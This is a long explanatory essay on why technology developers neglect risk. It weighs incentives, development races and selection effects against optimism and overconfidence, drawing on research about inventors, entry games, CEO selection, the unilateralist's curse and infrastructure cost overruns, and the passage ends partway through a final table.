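# Why technology developers neglect risk: incentives, competition and psychology

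## Two kinds of explanation and how to tell them apart

People who develop new technologies often expect too much of them and give too little weight to downside risk, meaning the chance and size of bad outcomes for the venture or for other people. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have proposed many explanations, and most fall into two families. A structural explanation attributes behaviour to the situation (the payoffs, rivals, rules and organisation around a person), so most people in the same place would act alike. A psychological explanation attributes it to how individuals judge and feel, so it would persist even if the incentives changed.

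### One launch, four explanations

Suppose an engineer named Ines founds a company to sell a cheap battery that stores solar power in flats. Her test team reports that some of the batteries may catch fire. Nobody can say how many, but she launches the product anyway.

Her investors may be the reason. If the battery sells, they could earn many times what they put in, and if it burns down a building, company law normally limits their loss to what they invested. Most of Ines's own reward is in shares, so she stands to gain and lose in much the same way.

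Or the reason may be that a competitor has a similar battery almost ready. If Ines waits six months for more tests, the competitor takes the market and its batteries cause the fires instead. She is in a development race, where the first to finish gains the most and taking more care means finishing later.

Ines may also have the odds wrong. Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. Overconfidence, a related bias, means overrating one's own ability or the accuracy of one's judgement.

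The last possibility is that many engineers had the same idea, but those who took the fire risk seriously never started, or told investors about it and got no money, so only Ines remained. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters, who wins funding or promotion and who survives, without any change in an individual. It belongs to both families, because the error is in Ines's thinking, but the situation put a person with that error in charge. The error need not be a bias. Van den Steen (2004) shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that a rational person who picks the option that seems most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances he has overestimated.

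The answer matters because different causes call for different remedies. Liability law or a rule that binds every competitor can change a founder's payoffs, but it will not correct a sincere belief that there will be no fires. A better forecast is of little use if the founder already knows the odds and profits from ignoring them.

### How the situation reaches the mind

Social structure can affect what people do with or without working through their beliefs. The philosophical review *Social structural explanation* illustrates how it can work without them, using a closed flask of water over a flame. The flask cracks whichever molecules strike the glass, so the heat and the closed lid explain the crack better than the path of any molecule. The review also describes Lisa, a feminist who dislikes housework but leaves her job because her husband earns more and childcare is expensive. Ines might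 be in Lisa's position. If her investors would replace any founder who delayed, her private view of the fire risk makes no difference to the launch. Lauren Ross, a philosopher of science, similarly describes social structure as a causal constraint.

In the other version, the situation shapes what people believe, and those beliefs then drive their conduct. Laboratory evidence supports this. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues randomly paired people and found that partners became more alike in how much they overrated their own rank. Roles may matter too. *Optimism bias in fans and sports reporters* reports that journalists whom the broadcaster ESPN had assigned to an American football team were, like the fans, too optimistic about its season. A founder who spends a year among enthusiastic colleagues may come to share a confidence she did not have at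 the start.

People can also reach a belief partly because it is useful or comforting to hold, which is called motivated reasoning. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) explains why a little of it could be normal. Expecting good things is pleasant now, and a slightly mistaken belief leads to decisions nearly as good as the best ones. In simplified form, let *e* be the size of the optimistic error, *ae* the pleasure it brings and *be*² the loss from worse decisions. The believer does best at *e* = *a*/(2*b*), which shrinks as mistakes become more harmful to the believer but never reaches zero. Harm to strangers adds nothing to *b* unless the believer cares about them or has to pay for it, so on this reasoning Ines has more room for comfortable beliefs about her neighbours' safety than about her own savings.

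The two kinds of explanation overlap, as the review acknowledges. Norms and ideologies are partly beliefs, and people's goals affect what they notice in their surroundings, so situation and person influence each other. In practice, one can tell the explanations apart by asking which would have changed the conduct, a different situation or a different person.

Changing the person can only matter if people carry the error from one setting to another, and psychologists disagree about how far this is true of overconfidence. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence. When they tested the same people twice, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.29 for overrating one's own score and 0.49 for excessive certainty, compared with more than 0.9 for ordinary personality measures taken a week apart. Newer work gives more support to a stable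 trait. For *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two research teams agreed on their tests and predictions in advance and gave 942 US adults tasks on which success was ostensibly random. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, go further and report a common core that is stable over short and long periods, although they acknowledge that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Overconfidence therefore probably has a stable component, but the situation could still account for much of it.

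In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate three meanings of "overconfidence": overestimating one's performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure of one's beliefs. On difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly think they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both errors reverse. Making a battery safe is difficult, so Ines could overrate her design while believing her competitors have better ones.

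### False belief and accepted risk

If Ines neglected the fire risk, she may have failed to see it because she sincerely thought fires were next to impossible, or she may have seen it and accepted it. The launch and the brochure calling the battery safe look the same either way. But if she accepted the risk, the brochure is strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly understating costs or risks, or overstating benefits, to win approval or money.

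Asking Ines whether she believes the brochure will not settle the question. Researchers look instead at what people do when a mistake would harm them. The own-stake test applies this to developers by inferring what they believe from what they do with their own money, career or safety. If Ines keeps one of the batteries beside her children's bedroom, she probably believes the brochure.

Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, ran an experiment on the same principle. They asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game and promised either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Among fans whose own team was playing, 81.0% picked it for $5 and 75.7% for $50, a difference that chance could easily produce. Many of those fans supported the stronger side and were right to pick it, so Simmons and Massey used bookmakers' point spreads to identify the likelier winner and compared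 the fans with neutral ones. The optimism remained, even among the 313 participants who passed a strict sincerity check, which included saying that they genuinely believed their prediction and were extremely motivated to be accurate. Simmons and Massey still suspect that a small share of fans named their team out of loyalty. Their result is good evidence that wishful predictions can be honest, though $50 is little compared with a founder's fortune, and fans, unlike founders, have no product to sell.

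Much larger payments do not seem to correct errors of reasoning either. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi up to $130, more than a month's income for most of them, for correct answers to problems that people commonly get wrong. The 1,236 participants took about 40% longer when the stakes were that high, but their performance improved significantly on only one of six tasks, and error rates stayed between 40% and 90%. A panel of 68 researchers had expected performance to rise by about a quarter between ordinary and very high stakes. None of the tasks measured optimism, so the study bears on Ines only indirectly. Both experiments also paid people for being right, whereas Ines is rewarded for launching, and neither shows what happens to a convenient belief when the incentive to hold it is removed.

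### Failure of the venture and harm to others

Ines's backers bear the loss if her company goes bankrupt. If her battery burns down the flat next door, the neighbours suffer external harm, which is loss that falls on people outside the venture who have not agreed to bear it. A customer's loss also counts as external harm if the brochure hid the danger from him.

Moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss, works differently in the two cases. When the danger is bankruptcy, Ines's investors know she is gambling with their money. They can pay in instalments, take a seat on the board or insist that she put in her savings. They may even want her to make a bet that will probably fail, because a fund with fifty such companies can do well if three succeed. Ines may therefore seem to neglect the risk of failure when everyone involved is making a reasonable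 bet.

The neighbours have no such protection, because they signed no contract and may not know the battery is there. Investors who watch Ines closely will protect their own money, which helps the neighbours only to the extent that a fire would also cost the company money. A remedy for one kind of moral hazard can also make the other worse. If Ines has put her savings into the company, she has more to lose from bankruptcy and so a stronger reason to ship batteries before the cash runs out.

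An own-stake test therefore has to match the risk in question. We can infer her view of the fire risk from the battery beside the bedroom, but not from her savings, which reflect her view of sales.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations fit the launch, so the launch cannot choose between them. They diverge when something in the situation changes.

| Explanation | Incentives change, people stay the same | People stake their own money or safety | No rival or investor | A warning arrives |
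|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others bear the losses | Conduct changes | They avoid the product or make it safer | Less risk, unless outsiders still bear the harm | They act if ignoring it would cost them |
| A rival would launch anyway | Conduct changes if rivals face the same change | They are reluctant, but may still launch | They slow down | They believe it and launch |
| The developer misjudges the odds | Conduct persists | They stake freely | Conduct persists | They explain it away |
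| Only those who misjudge get this far | Conduct persists until other people enter | They stake freely | More cautious people appear among developers | Those who heed it leave and the rest continue |

These are tendencies, and each column has exceptions. Motivated reasoning is an exception in the first, because a belief that grew out of the payoffs may fade after the payoffs change, perhaps slowly. In the second, a person who risks her own safety may understand the danger and accept it, as some mountaineers do. The column on warnings is the hardest to interpret, because organisations usually get a series of ambiguous warnings instead of a single clear one, and each that passes without disaster makes the next easier to accept. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for a group's gradual acceptance of warning signs it once treated as unacceptable. Deadlines and habits of judgement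 can both contribute to it.

### Why one accident seldom decides

Suppose one of the batteries burns down a building, and investigators find the test team's report in Ines's files. The report now looks like a plain warning that she must have understood. Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, first published in 1975, describes three experiments in which people who learned how an event had turned out came to see that outcome as relatively inevitable. Fischhoff called this creeping determinism, and later writers call it hindsight bias. According to *I knew it all along*, the effect persisted in a follow-up experiment even when Fischhoff told participants about it and asked them to avoid it.

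The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's online catalogue of repeated experiments lists three attempts to reproduce *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). Two failed, and one, with 890 participants, succeeded. The team that succeeded also reproduced a related study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), with 608 participants. FORRT's page on that study gives a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. An investigator should expect some distortion from hindsight without assuming that it outweighs everything else. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) classes the bias as a form of overconfidence, so people who call a developer overconfident after an accident may be overconfident themselves.

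Even an investigator with perfect foresight would have trouble judging from the report in the files whether Ines was reckless, because people study cases that ended badly. The investigator would need to know how many other companies had a similar report, launched, and never had a fire. If most did, the report is weak evidence against Ines.

Business history has the opposite gap. Firms that follow risky strategies tend to end up with very high or very low results, according to a Stanford GSB (2004) summary of work by the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell. The low performers close or change course, and information about them becomes scarce. Anyone who looks only at successful firms will therefore see risk-taking and success go together. The investigator has a file of disasters, whereas Ines may have studied successful firms before her launch.

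For a related reason, motives are weak evidence. Ines's shares could explain why she launched, since they would make her rich, but they could just as easily have explained a delay, since she might have wanted to protect them from a ruinous lawsuit. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and a motive that would have accounted for either decision fails that test. It would be better to compare the decisions of founders who hold shares with those of founders on a fixed salary whose batteries are equally likely to burn.

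## Inventors and market entrants: biased judgement or selection

Independent inventors work on their own ideas, mostly with their own money. They are a good group in which to look for errors of judgement, because if they expect too much, the cause can hardly be an investor who shares their losses or a rival about to launch. Canada has unusually good records of them. The Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, assessed inventions for a fee and told the inventors how promising their ideas were. The economist Thomas Astebro and his colleagues later traced what became of the ideas and the money.

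### Canadian inventors and the advice to stop

Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions. Only 7–9% of them reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money and six earned returns above 1,400%, so at most about 30 of all the inventions, fewer than 3 in 100, made a profit. Someone who had bought a share of every invention would still have earned 11.4% a year before tax, because a few very large gains made up for the losses. Astebro finds that this return is better than that of a risk-free investment but worse than that of high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds over the long run.

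Each inventor, though, owns only one idea from the portfolio and may know that it will probably earn nothing. People who know the odds are poor still buy lottery tickets, because a small chance of a fortune appeals to them. If inventors resemble these ticket buyers, they are knowingly making a poor bet, and their forecasts don't need correcting.

Astebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015), in *Skewness seeking*, ran a laboratory experiment to find out where this taste for long shots comes from. Students and mature executives chose between lotteries, and both groups took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a very large prize. This could be due to love of risk, in which each extra dollar gives more satisfaction than the one before, to optimism, or to a tendency to exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. For example, a ticket that costs $150 and carries a 1% chance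 of $10,000 is worth $100 on average, but a buyer who treats 1% as if it were 2% will value it at $200. The results did not support love of risk, so the taste for long shots seems to come from how people handle probabilities. That makes it closer to an error of judgement than the comparison with lottery tickets suggests. Even so, an inventor who gives too much weight to a known 3% chance differs from one who believes his chance is 50%, because only the second would be surprised to fail.

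The program's advice helps to tell these inventors apart, since a person who knows the odds has less reason to dispute them. Astebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that after reliable advice to stop, 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after that advice. The inventors were also more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference to whether they persevered. Adomdza's thesis on clients of a Canadian evaluation agency, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, likewise found that optimism mattered and overconfidence did not. It found that the illusion of control, the belief that one can steer outcomes that depend on chance, mattered too.

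Past spending also mattered. According to Astebro and colleagues, inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000 after the advice. This could be sunk-cost bias, which means letting money that can't be recovered influence a decision about the future. But *The impact of learning and overconfidence on entrepreneurial entry* describes a computer model that suggests another explanation. In the model, people learn about their prospects as they go, and even entrepreneurs who revise their beliefs perfectly tend to persist longer if they paid more to enter. This is probably because people pay a high price to enter only when they start with a high opinion of their prospects, which takes more bad news to overturn. Inventors who have spent a lot may also have more to spend.

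The link with optimism is harder to explain away, although it too comes from a survey, and deciding to carry on may lead people to describe themselves more hopefully. Enjoyment could explain some of the time that inventors kept spending, since many people like to tinker, but it explains the money less well. By the own-stake test, inventors who pay for a project out of their own savings probably believe in it. However, about seven in ten stopped spending money when the program told them to, so the people still trying to bring a poor invention to market were those who were harder to persuade.

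### Faith in technology among people who invent nothing

Inventors might be unusual people, or they might share an attitude to technology that most people have. Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) argue in *The Technology Effect* that successful technologies are memorable while failed ones disappear from view, so people come to expect success whenever technology is involved.

To test this, they asked 63 undergraduates to make six investment decisions. Each time, a student divided an imaginary $100,000 between a deposit paying a fixed 5% and shares in some industry. The shares had an average expected return of 6.5% and the same printed odds in every decision, and only the name of the industry changed. Students put 43.2% of the money into shares when the industry was technological, such as nanotechnology or medical devices, and 38.7% when it was an ordinary one, such as restaurants or insurance.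 The difference came almost entirely from students who saw a graph of strongly rising past prices. They put 46.1% into technology shares, compared with 38.4% to 40.5% for the other combinations of industry and graph, including ordinary industries with rising prices. When 84 other students divided a sum among five technological and five ordinary industries, they put 60% of it into the technological ones.

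The students may have been acting shrewdly, because someone who expects other buyers to become excited about nanotechnology can reasonably buy its shares before the price rises. Clark and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which other people's excitement was a reason for caution. Each of 143 students imagined working for a company that mined the metal thorium and, as one of a group of five, privately requested a share of next year's supply. If the five requests totalled more than the supply, nobody in the group received anything. Otherwise each student received sweets in proportion to his request. The supply had either a 20% or a 50% chance of exceeding a guaranteed minimum, and the students read that any increase would come from solar power, from swarm robotics (many small robots working together) or from random variation in mining.

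Requests averaged 20.1 units with swarm robotics, 16.7 with solar power and 17.3 with random variation. The difference between the two technologies is weak evidence, because it is statistically significant only if one decides beforehand to test for a difference in one direction. The groups differed more clearly in how they responded to the odds. Students in the swarm-robotics group asked for 11 units more at a 50% chance than at 20%, while requests in the other two groups hardly changed. But asking for more when the odds improve is not in itself a mistake, and at 20% requests were not significantly higher for the unfamiliar robots. The investment experiment is better evidence of excessive optimism, because its odds stayed fixed.

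In a final study, students sorted words on a computer as fast as they could. Nearly all of them were quicker when words about technology shared a category with words about success rather than failure. This was true of 58 of 60 students when the technology words named industries, and 49 of 53 when they named products. The result shows that people associate technology with success, but not that they forecast it wrongly. All the participants were students with little or no money at stake. Still, the results suggest that the inventors' optimism was not unique to inventors, and that outside investors may be a poor check on it.

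### A market with too few places

People who enter a market can misjudge their competitors as well as their own ideas. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), devised a game to measure this. Players decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter an imaginary market. In each round, they knew whether the market had two, four, six or eight places. Entrants who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, with larger shares going to higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out neither won nor lost.

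When the number of entrants *E* is at least the capacity *c*, the entrants together earn 50 − 10(*E* − *c*) dollars. As a group, they break even when entrants exceed capacity by five and lose money beyond that. With a capacity of four and ten entrants, for instance, six people lose $10 each and the group loses $10 overall.

In half the game, chance determined the ranks. In the other half, they depended on a skill test that players took after making all their decisions. The prizes and losses were identical, so a love of risk or of large prizes should have produced the same amount of entry in both halves, but more players entered when ranks depended on skill. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and most of these forecasts were unbiased. Many therefore entered a market they expected to be crowded, apparently because they thought others would rank lower.

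For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo announced in advance that players would earn more if they were good at the test, so the volunteers tended to think well of their own skill. Facing other confident players should have made them more careful, but the extra entry in the skill rounds grew, and entrants lost money on average. Camerer and Lovallo called this error reference group neglect, because players seemed to compare themselves with people in general and forget that everyone else in the room had also chosen to come. A new industry resembles these sessions more than the ordinary ones, since most people who start a firm in it have some reason to think they are good at the work.

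Real founders make a similar mistake. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, players in an entry game, and professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it. All three groups based their decisions mainly on how they judged their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This neglect can also keep people from entering, because someone who finds a task hard may forget that it is equally hard for everyone else. When Don Moore and Daylian Cain ran entry games in 2007, too many players entered easy contests and too few entered difficult ones.

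That makes new technology harder to explain in this way, because developing it is difficult. But a task's difficulty is separate from the size of its market. Briony Pulford, a psychologist at the University of Leicester, ran a game about opening restaurants. Live Science's *Overconfidence Ensures Failure in Business* reports that players entered too often when success depended on skill, especially when the market had room for few restaurants. Overcrowding is therefore most likely where many people feel competent but few can succeed, which describes phone app development better than fusion reactor development.

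Grieco and Hogarth interpret the game differently. People often prefer to bet on uncertain things they feel they understand, and in the skill rounds players were betting on their own ability. They could therefore have entered because they preferred to bet on their own competence, without overrating it, and Grieco and Hogarth found support for this in their own experiment. But this preference would explain why volunteers entered at a loss only if they were willing to give up money to act on it.

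### How unbiased people come to look overconfident

Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, question whether the failure of so many new firms is evidence of bias. In their model, potential entrepreneurs estimate their own skill imperfectly. The estimates are right on average, so the population is neither overconfident nor underconfident. People enter if their estimates make the expected profit positive, but succeed only if their true skill exceeds a threshold. Some people with little skill overestimate it, enter and fail. Others have enough skill to succeed but underestimate it and never enter. Observers see the failures but not the missed successes, and therefore conclude that people are too confident.

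The failure rate in the model depends heavily on how closely people's estimates track their true skill. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each combination of settings. In a market where entry was cheap and only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 84.4% of entrants failed when the estimates carried no information, compared with 8.0% when the correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.9. More than half of the entrants overestimated their skill in every case, because high estimates led people to enter. Even when the researchers made the whole population underrate itself by 0.9 standard deviations, 22.4% of entrants to the same market failed with estimates of moderate quality.

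This changes how one should read surveys of founders. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a well-known survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988). In it, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed, but only 39% gave other businesses like theirs so good a chance. The sample leaves out everyone who considered a business and decided against it, so it consists of people whose estimates came out high. Such people would look overconfident even if the population they came from had no bias.

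The model explains the entry game less well. Hogarth and Karelaia correctly point out that more entry in the skill rounds does not prove overconfidence, since knowing even a little about one's ability can justify a bet that would otherwise be unwise. But the entrepreneurs in their model allow for the weakness of their estimates, so as a group they should not lose money. Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers did lose money, and neglect of the competition explains that better than noise alone.

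People who take their estimates at face value can lose money even if those estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten teams estimate what a new battery would earn. The true figure is $10 million. Each team's estimate is unbiased, with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of $4 million, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Developing the battery costs $12 million, so no team should do it, but each will go ahead if its own estimate is above the cost.

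Some teams will estimate too low and some too high, and the highest estimate is the one that matters. If *v* is the true value and *s* the standard error, the highest estimate averages *v* + *ks*, where *k* depends on the number of teams. For ten teams *k* is about 1.5, so the most hopeful team expects the battery to earn roughly $16 million.

| Number of teams | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard errors (*k*) | Chance that at least one team goes ahead |
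|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98% |
| 50 | 2.25 | Over 99.9% |

If Ines leads the most hopeful team, an outsider will correctly judge her much too optimistic. Yet her methods are no worse than anyone else's, so a course on avoiding bias would not help her. She would benefit from learning that nine other teams had assessed the same battery and rated it lower, because she could then lower her own estimate.

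The same reasoning underlies Van den Steen's result about one person choosing among several options. He also shows that this person will tend to credit successes to his own choice and blame failures on outside factors. This follows from the original error and doesn't require vanity, since someone who was sure he had chosen well has to look elsewhere for the reason when things go badly. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on why decisions so often disappoint the people who make them. It also applies the idea to scientists, who can be right on average and still too confident about new findings.

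Noise and bias can operate together. Artinger and Powell (2016), in *Entrepreneurial failure*, tested both explanations in the same experiments. If mistakes were purely random, people should miss good opportunities about as often as they pursue bad ones. Experimenters can count both kinds of mistake, which observers of real markets cannot. Random errors accounted for 60% of the excess entry, but players entered wrongly more often than they stayed out wrongly, and their confidence explained part of the excess that noise did not. Excess entry was worst in small, risky markets, the sort that often attract entrepreneurs. The 60% figure is specific to these games and would presumably rise if the markets were harder to judge, but the finding that random error and overconfidence both contribute applies more widely.

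### Who gets the money and the promotion

Founders who decide to go ahead usually need money, so investors make a further selection among them. Hogarth and Karelaia note that venture capitalists give great weight to the management team, including the founder's self-confidence, and that in one study the founder's desire for success was the most important criterion. An investor who cannot observe skill directly may reasonably treat confidence as a sign of it, but he will also back people who overestimate themselves. If he shares the students' faith in unfamiliar technology, his error adds to the founders'.

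Promotion within established firms can also select for overconfidence. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models managers who compete to become chief executive and are judged on their results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they choose riskier projects, and their results are more often very good or very bad. A very bad result hurts a manager's chances no more than a mediocre one, since neither wins the job.

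A simplified calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose ten equally able managers each run one project and the best result wins. Nine choose projects with the same spread of outcomes, and the tenth chooses one with the same average but twice the spread. The tenth manager wins about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the others. With only two managers, he would have no advantage, because a wider spread helps only when a manager must beat several others.

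Goel and Thakor do not regard this as a failure of the promotion system. A chief executive who judges risk accurately but dislikes it will turn down projects that shareholders would want, and a moderate amount of overconfidence offsets his caution. Shareholders in the model do better for it, up to a point, and the board dismisses a chief executive whose overconfidence goes beyond that point. The people at the top of firms would then be somewhat overconfident, on average, even if nobody became more so on the way up. (A job can also alter what its holder believes, as happens with debaters who have to defend an assigned side, but selection does not need that.)

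However, some evidence links success to less biased judgement. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a study in which financial traders who were less prone to the illusion of control earned more performance-related pay, and another in which the more successful entrepreneurs on a management course were less overconfident about uncertain quantities. Traders get quick and frequent results, so people can tell sooner whether they are skilled or just lucky. A manager who oversees one large project every five years may reach the top before anyone can tell.

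### Losses that benefit an industry

In *Rational Entrepreneurs or Optimistic Martyrs?* (1997), the economists Giovanni Dosi and Dan Lovallo argue that excess entry by overconfident founders may benefit an industry even as the founders lose their own money. In a young industry, nobody knows which designs will work. Realistic investors would try too few of them, because whoever tests a design that fails bears the whole loss, while competitors learn from it for free. Overconfident founders try more designs, and most go bankrupt, but later firms can see what they did, hire their engineers and avoid their mistakes.

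Hogarth and Karelaia disagree that overconfidence benefits society. In their simulations, moving a population from severe underconfidence to severe overconfidence reduced missed opportunities by 52% in a large market but only 19% in a small one, and it increased failures in both. Better estimates of skill reduced both missed opportunities and failures. They would therefore train founders to judge themselves more accurately, through practice and honest feedback, instead of encouraging them to be bold.

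Much of this dispute is about which effects to count. Hogarth and Karelaia's model leaves out what other firms learn from a failure, which Dosi and Lovallo treat as the whole benefit. Dosi and Lovallo's argument is strongest when failures are visible and competitors can use the lesson. It is weak when ten firms fail for the same reason, since others learn very little from the tenth bankruptcy, and the entry game suggests that such crowding is common. Better self-knowledge would not solve the problem Dosi and Lovallo describe, because an inventor who correctly sees that his failure would mainly help others may rationally decide not to try.

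Astebro's inventors fit the argument moderately well. Most lost money, yet their inventions as a group earned a positive but mediocre return, even without counting what other people learned from them.

### When other people bear the loss

Bankruptcy stops a team that overestimates its battery's sales, but a team that overestimates its safety may prosper while the neighbours bear the loss.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) apply the reasoning about the ten teams to harm of this kind. They imagine several well-meaning people who could each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing research on a dangerous virus. Each person acts if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. Because one person is enough, whoever has the most favourable estimate effectively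 decides, and each additional person able to take the step makes it more likely. The figures are the same as in the table above. If the step's true balance of good over harm is half a standard error below zero, a single person would go ahead 31% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten people does is 98%.

The harm in this example comes from the spread in people's estimates and each person's freedom to act alone, even though nobody is reckless, selfish, biased or racing for a prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should talk to one another, or hold back if they notice that they alone are in favour. If the ten people averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of going ahead would fall from 98% to about 6%.

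That calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. Ten engineers who learned from the same mistaken textbook would gain little from averaging their estimates. The curse also reverses when any one person can block a decision, since the most pessimistic estimate then prevails and a group may abandon something worth doing. The calculation also assumes that people care about the harm. A firm that ignores its neighbours' losses will go ahead on a less favourable estimate than a well-meaning firm would, which makes the problem worse.

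The studies of inventors and entrants don't show how closely errors about success are related to errors about safety. Astebro's inventors risked their own savings, which shows only how well they expected their inventions to sell. If optimism is a general trait, someone who dismisses an expert's view of the market would probably also dismiss a safety warning. But they could equally be hopeful about customers and strict about safety, as many engineers are.

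The mining experiment comes closest to measuring harm to others, because a student who asked for too much could leave all five members of the group with nothing. But the other members were fictitious, and the student could lose his own sweets too. In the entry game, an overconfident player who lost $10 paid it himself, and anyone whose place he took had at least agreed to play.

Selection also works differently when other people bear the loss. Firms that are overconfident about sales eventually lose money and tend to close. Overconfidence about safety can instead help a firm survive, because the firm spends less on tests and gets its product to market sooner. This advantage lasts as long as accidents are rare or somebody else pays for them. Because a dangerous product does the most damage when it sells well, a founder who judges the market correctly can do more harm than one who misjudges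 it.

Dosi and Lovallo's argument also changes when failure harms other people. Their "martyrs" are useful partly because they volunteer to bear the losses from the experiment. If a battery burns down a block of flats, competitors will also learn from it and build better batteries, but the residents did not agree to take that risk.

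## Large construction projects: honest error or deliberate understatement

The Canadian inventors mostly spent their own money, so they had little reason to mislead anyone about their prospects. People who plan railways, tunnels and concert halls spend other people's money and need a government or investors to approve the project first. A low cost estimate makes approval more likely. If the project then costs far more, its planners may have believed the estimate or may have known it was too low.

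In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) distinguish two explanations for inaccurate forecasts: delusion, which is sincere optimism, and deception, which is strategic misrepresentation, usually by people competing for funds. In a study of 44 urban rail projects, construction cost an average of 45% more than forecast, after allowing for inflation, and a quarter of the projects ran over by at least 60%. Passenger numbers averaged about half the forecast. A line that matched both averages would have cost almost three times as much per passenger as its planners had promised.

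### How honest estimates come out too low

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when they know that most similar tasks have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% finished late. The usual explanation is that people take an "inside view", in which they think through the steps of their own plan and ignore how similar plans turned out.

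A second source of honest error is anchoring, in which the first number people consider pulls their later estimates towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Anchoring also affects professionals. When researchers gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, agents who saw higher prices gave higher valuations, although they insisted that they had ignored the asking price.

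Planners of construction projects anchor on their first plan. They know that something will go wrong, so they add a reserve, but they set it as a modest share of the planned cost, and it is usually too small.

New technology seems to make this worse. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 44 "pioneer process plants", chemical plants built with new technology for firms such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. Final construction costs were more than twice the first estimates, and managers still underestimated costs at every later stage. A year after start-up, about half the plants produced less than 75% of their intended output, and a quarter produced less than 50%.

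These firms were spending their own money, but that doesn't rule out deception, because managers compete for a firm's budget. Ordinary process plants offer a more informative comparison. The same companies own both kinds of plant, so the incentives are similar, yet forecasts for ordinary plants are more accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since firms build ordinary plants more often. That explanation favours honest error, though new technology is also harder for even a careful forecaster to predict.

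### Who gains from a low estimate

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain deception by tracing a chain of people who act on one another's behalf. In their example, a local government wants to build a road tunnel under a city and asks the state government to pay for it.

Taxpayers, at the top of the chain, want a useful tunnel at a low price. The politicians who act for them also want to win the next election, and perhaps to leave a monument. A large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from first planning to opening, while a term of office lasts about four, so the politician who announces the tunnel will probably have left office by the time the final bill arrives.

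The local government knows more about the tunnel than the state does, and it is competing with other cities for the same money. If it submits a realistic figure and another city submits an optimistic one, the other city may get the grant. The local government's planners and consultants want to please their client and win the next contract. One British planner told interviewers that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to report them, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

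Building firms are the last party with a reason to understate costs. The lowest bid usually wins, and experienced bidders know that the design will change during construction. Unless the contract fixes the price, a firm can bid below its true costs and recover the difference by overcharging for the changes. Each party can therefore lower the estimate a little, so no single party has to make up the whole understatement.

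The chain shows only that people have motives. Interviews provide better evidence, and *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) recounts some of them. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, spoke to a young planner who had estimated that an extension to a light-rail line would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to produce twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required. When she refused, he asked her superior to give the job to someone else. This was plainly a deliberate attempt to inflate the forecast. Wachs heard similar accounts in city after city, but people who agree to such interviews are not a random sample, so we cannot tell from their accounts how much of the average overrun comes from lying.

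Some planners defend deliberate understatement, arguing that a generous budget invites contractors to waste money, or that the project will benefit society and deserves to be built whatever the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a false estimate can prevent another project that would have done more good from being built.

### When to expect error, deception or both

Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect honest error where people get little chance to learn from past decisions, and deception where those who propose a project have different interests from those who pay for it.

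| | Frequent, clear feedback | Rare or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests agree** | Few errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (start-ups owned mostly by their founders) |
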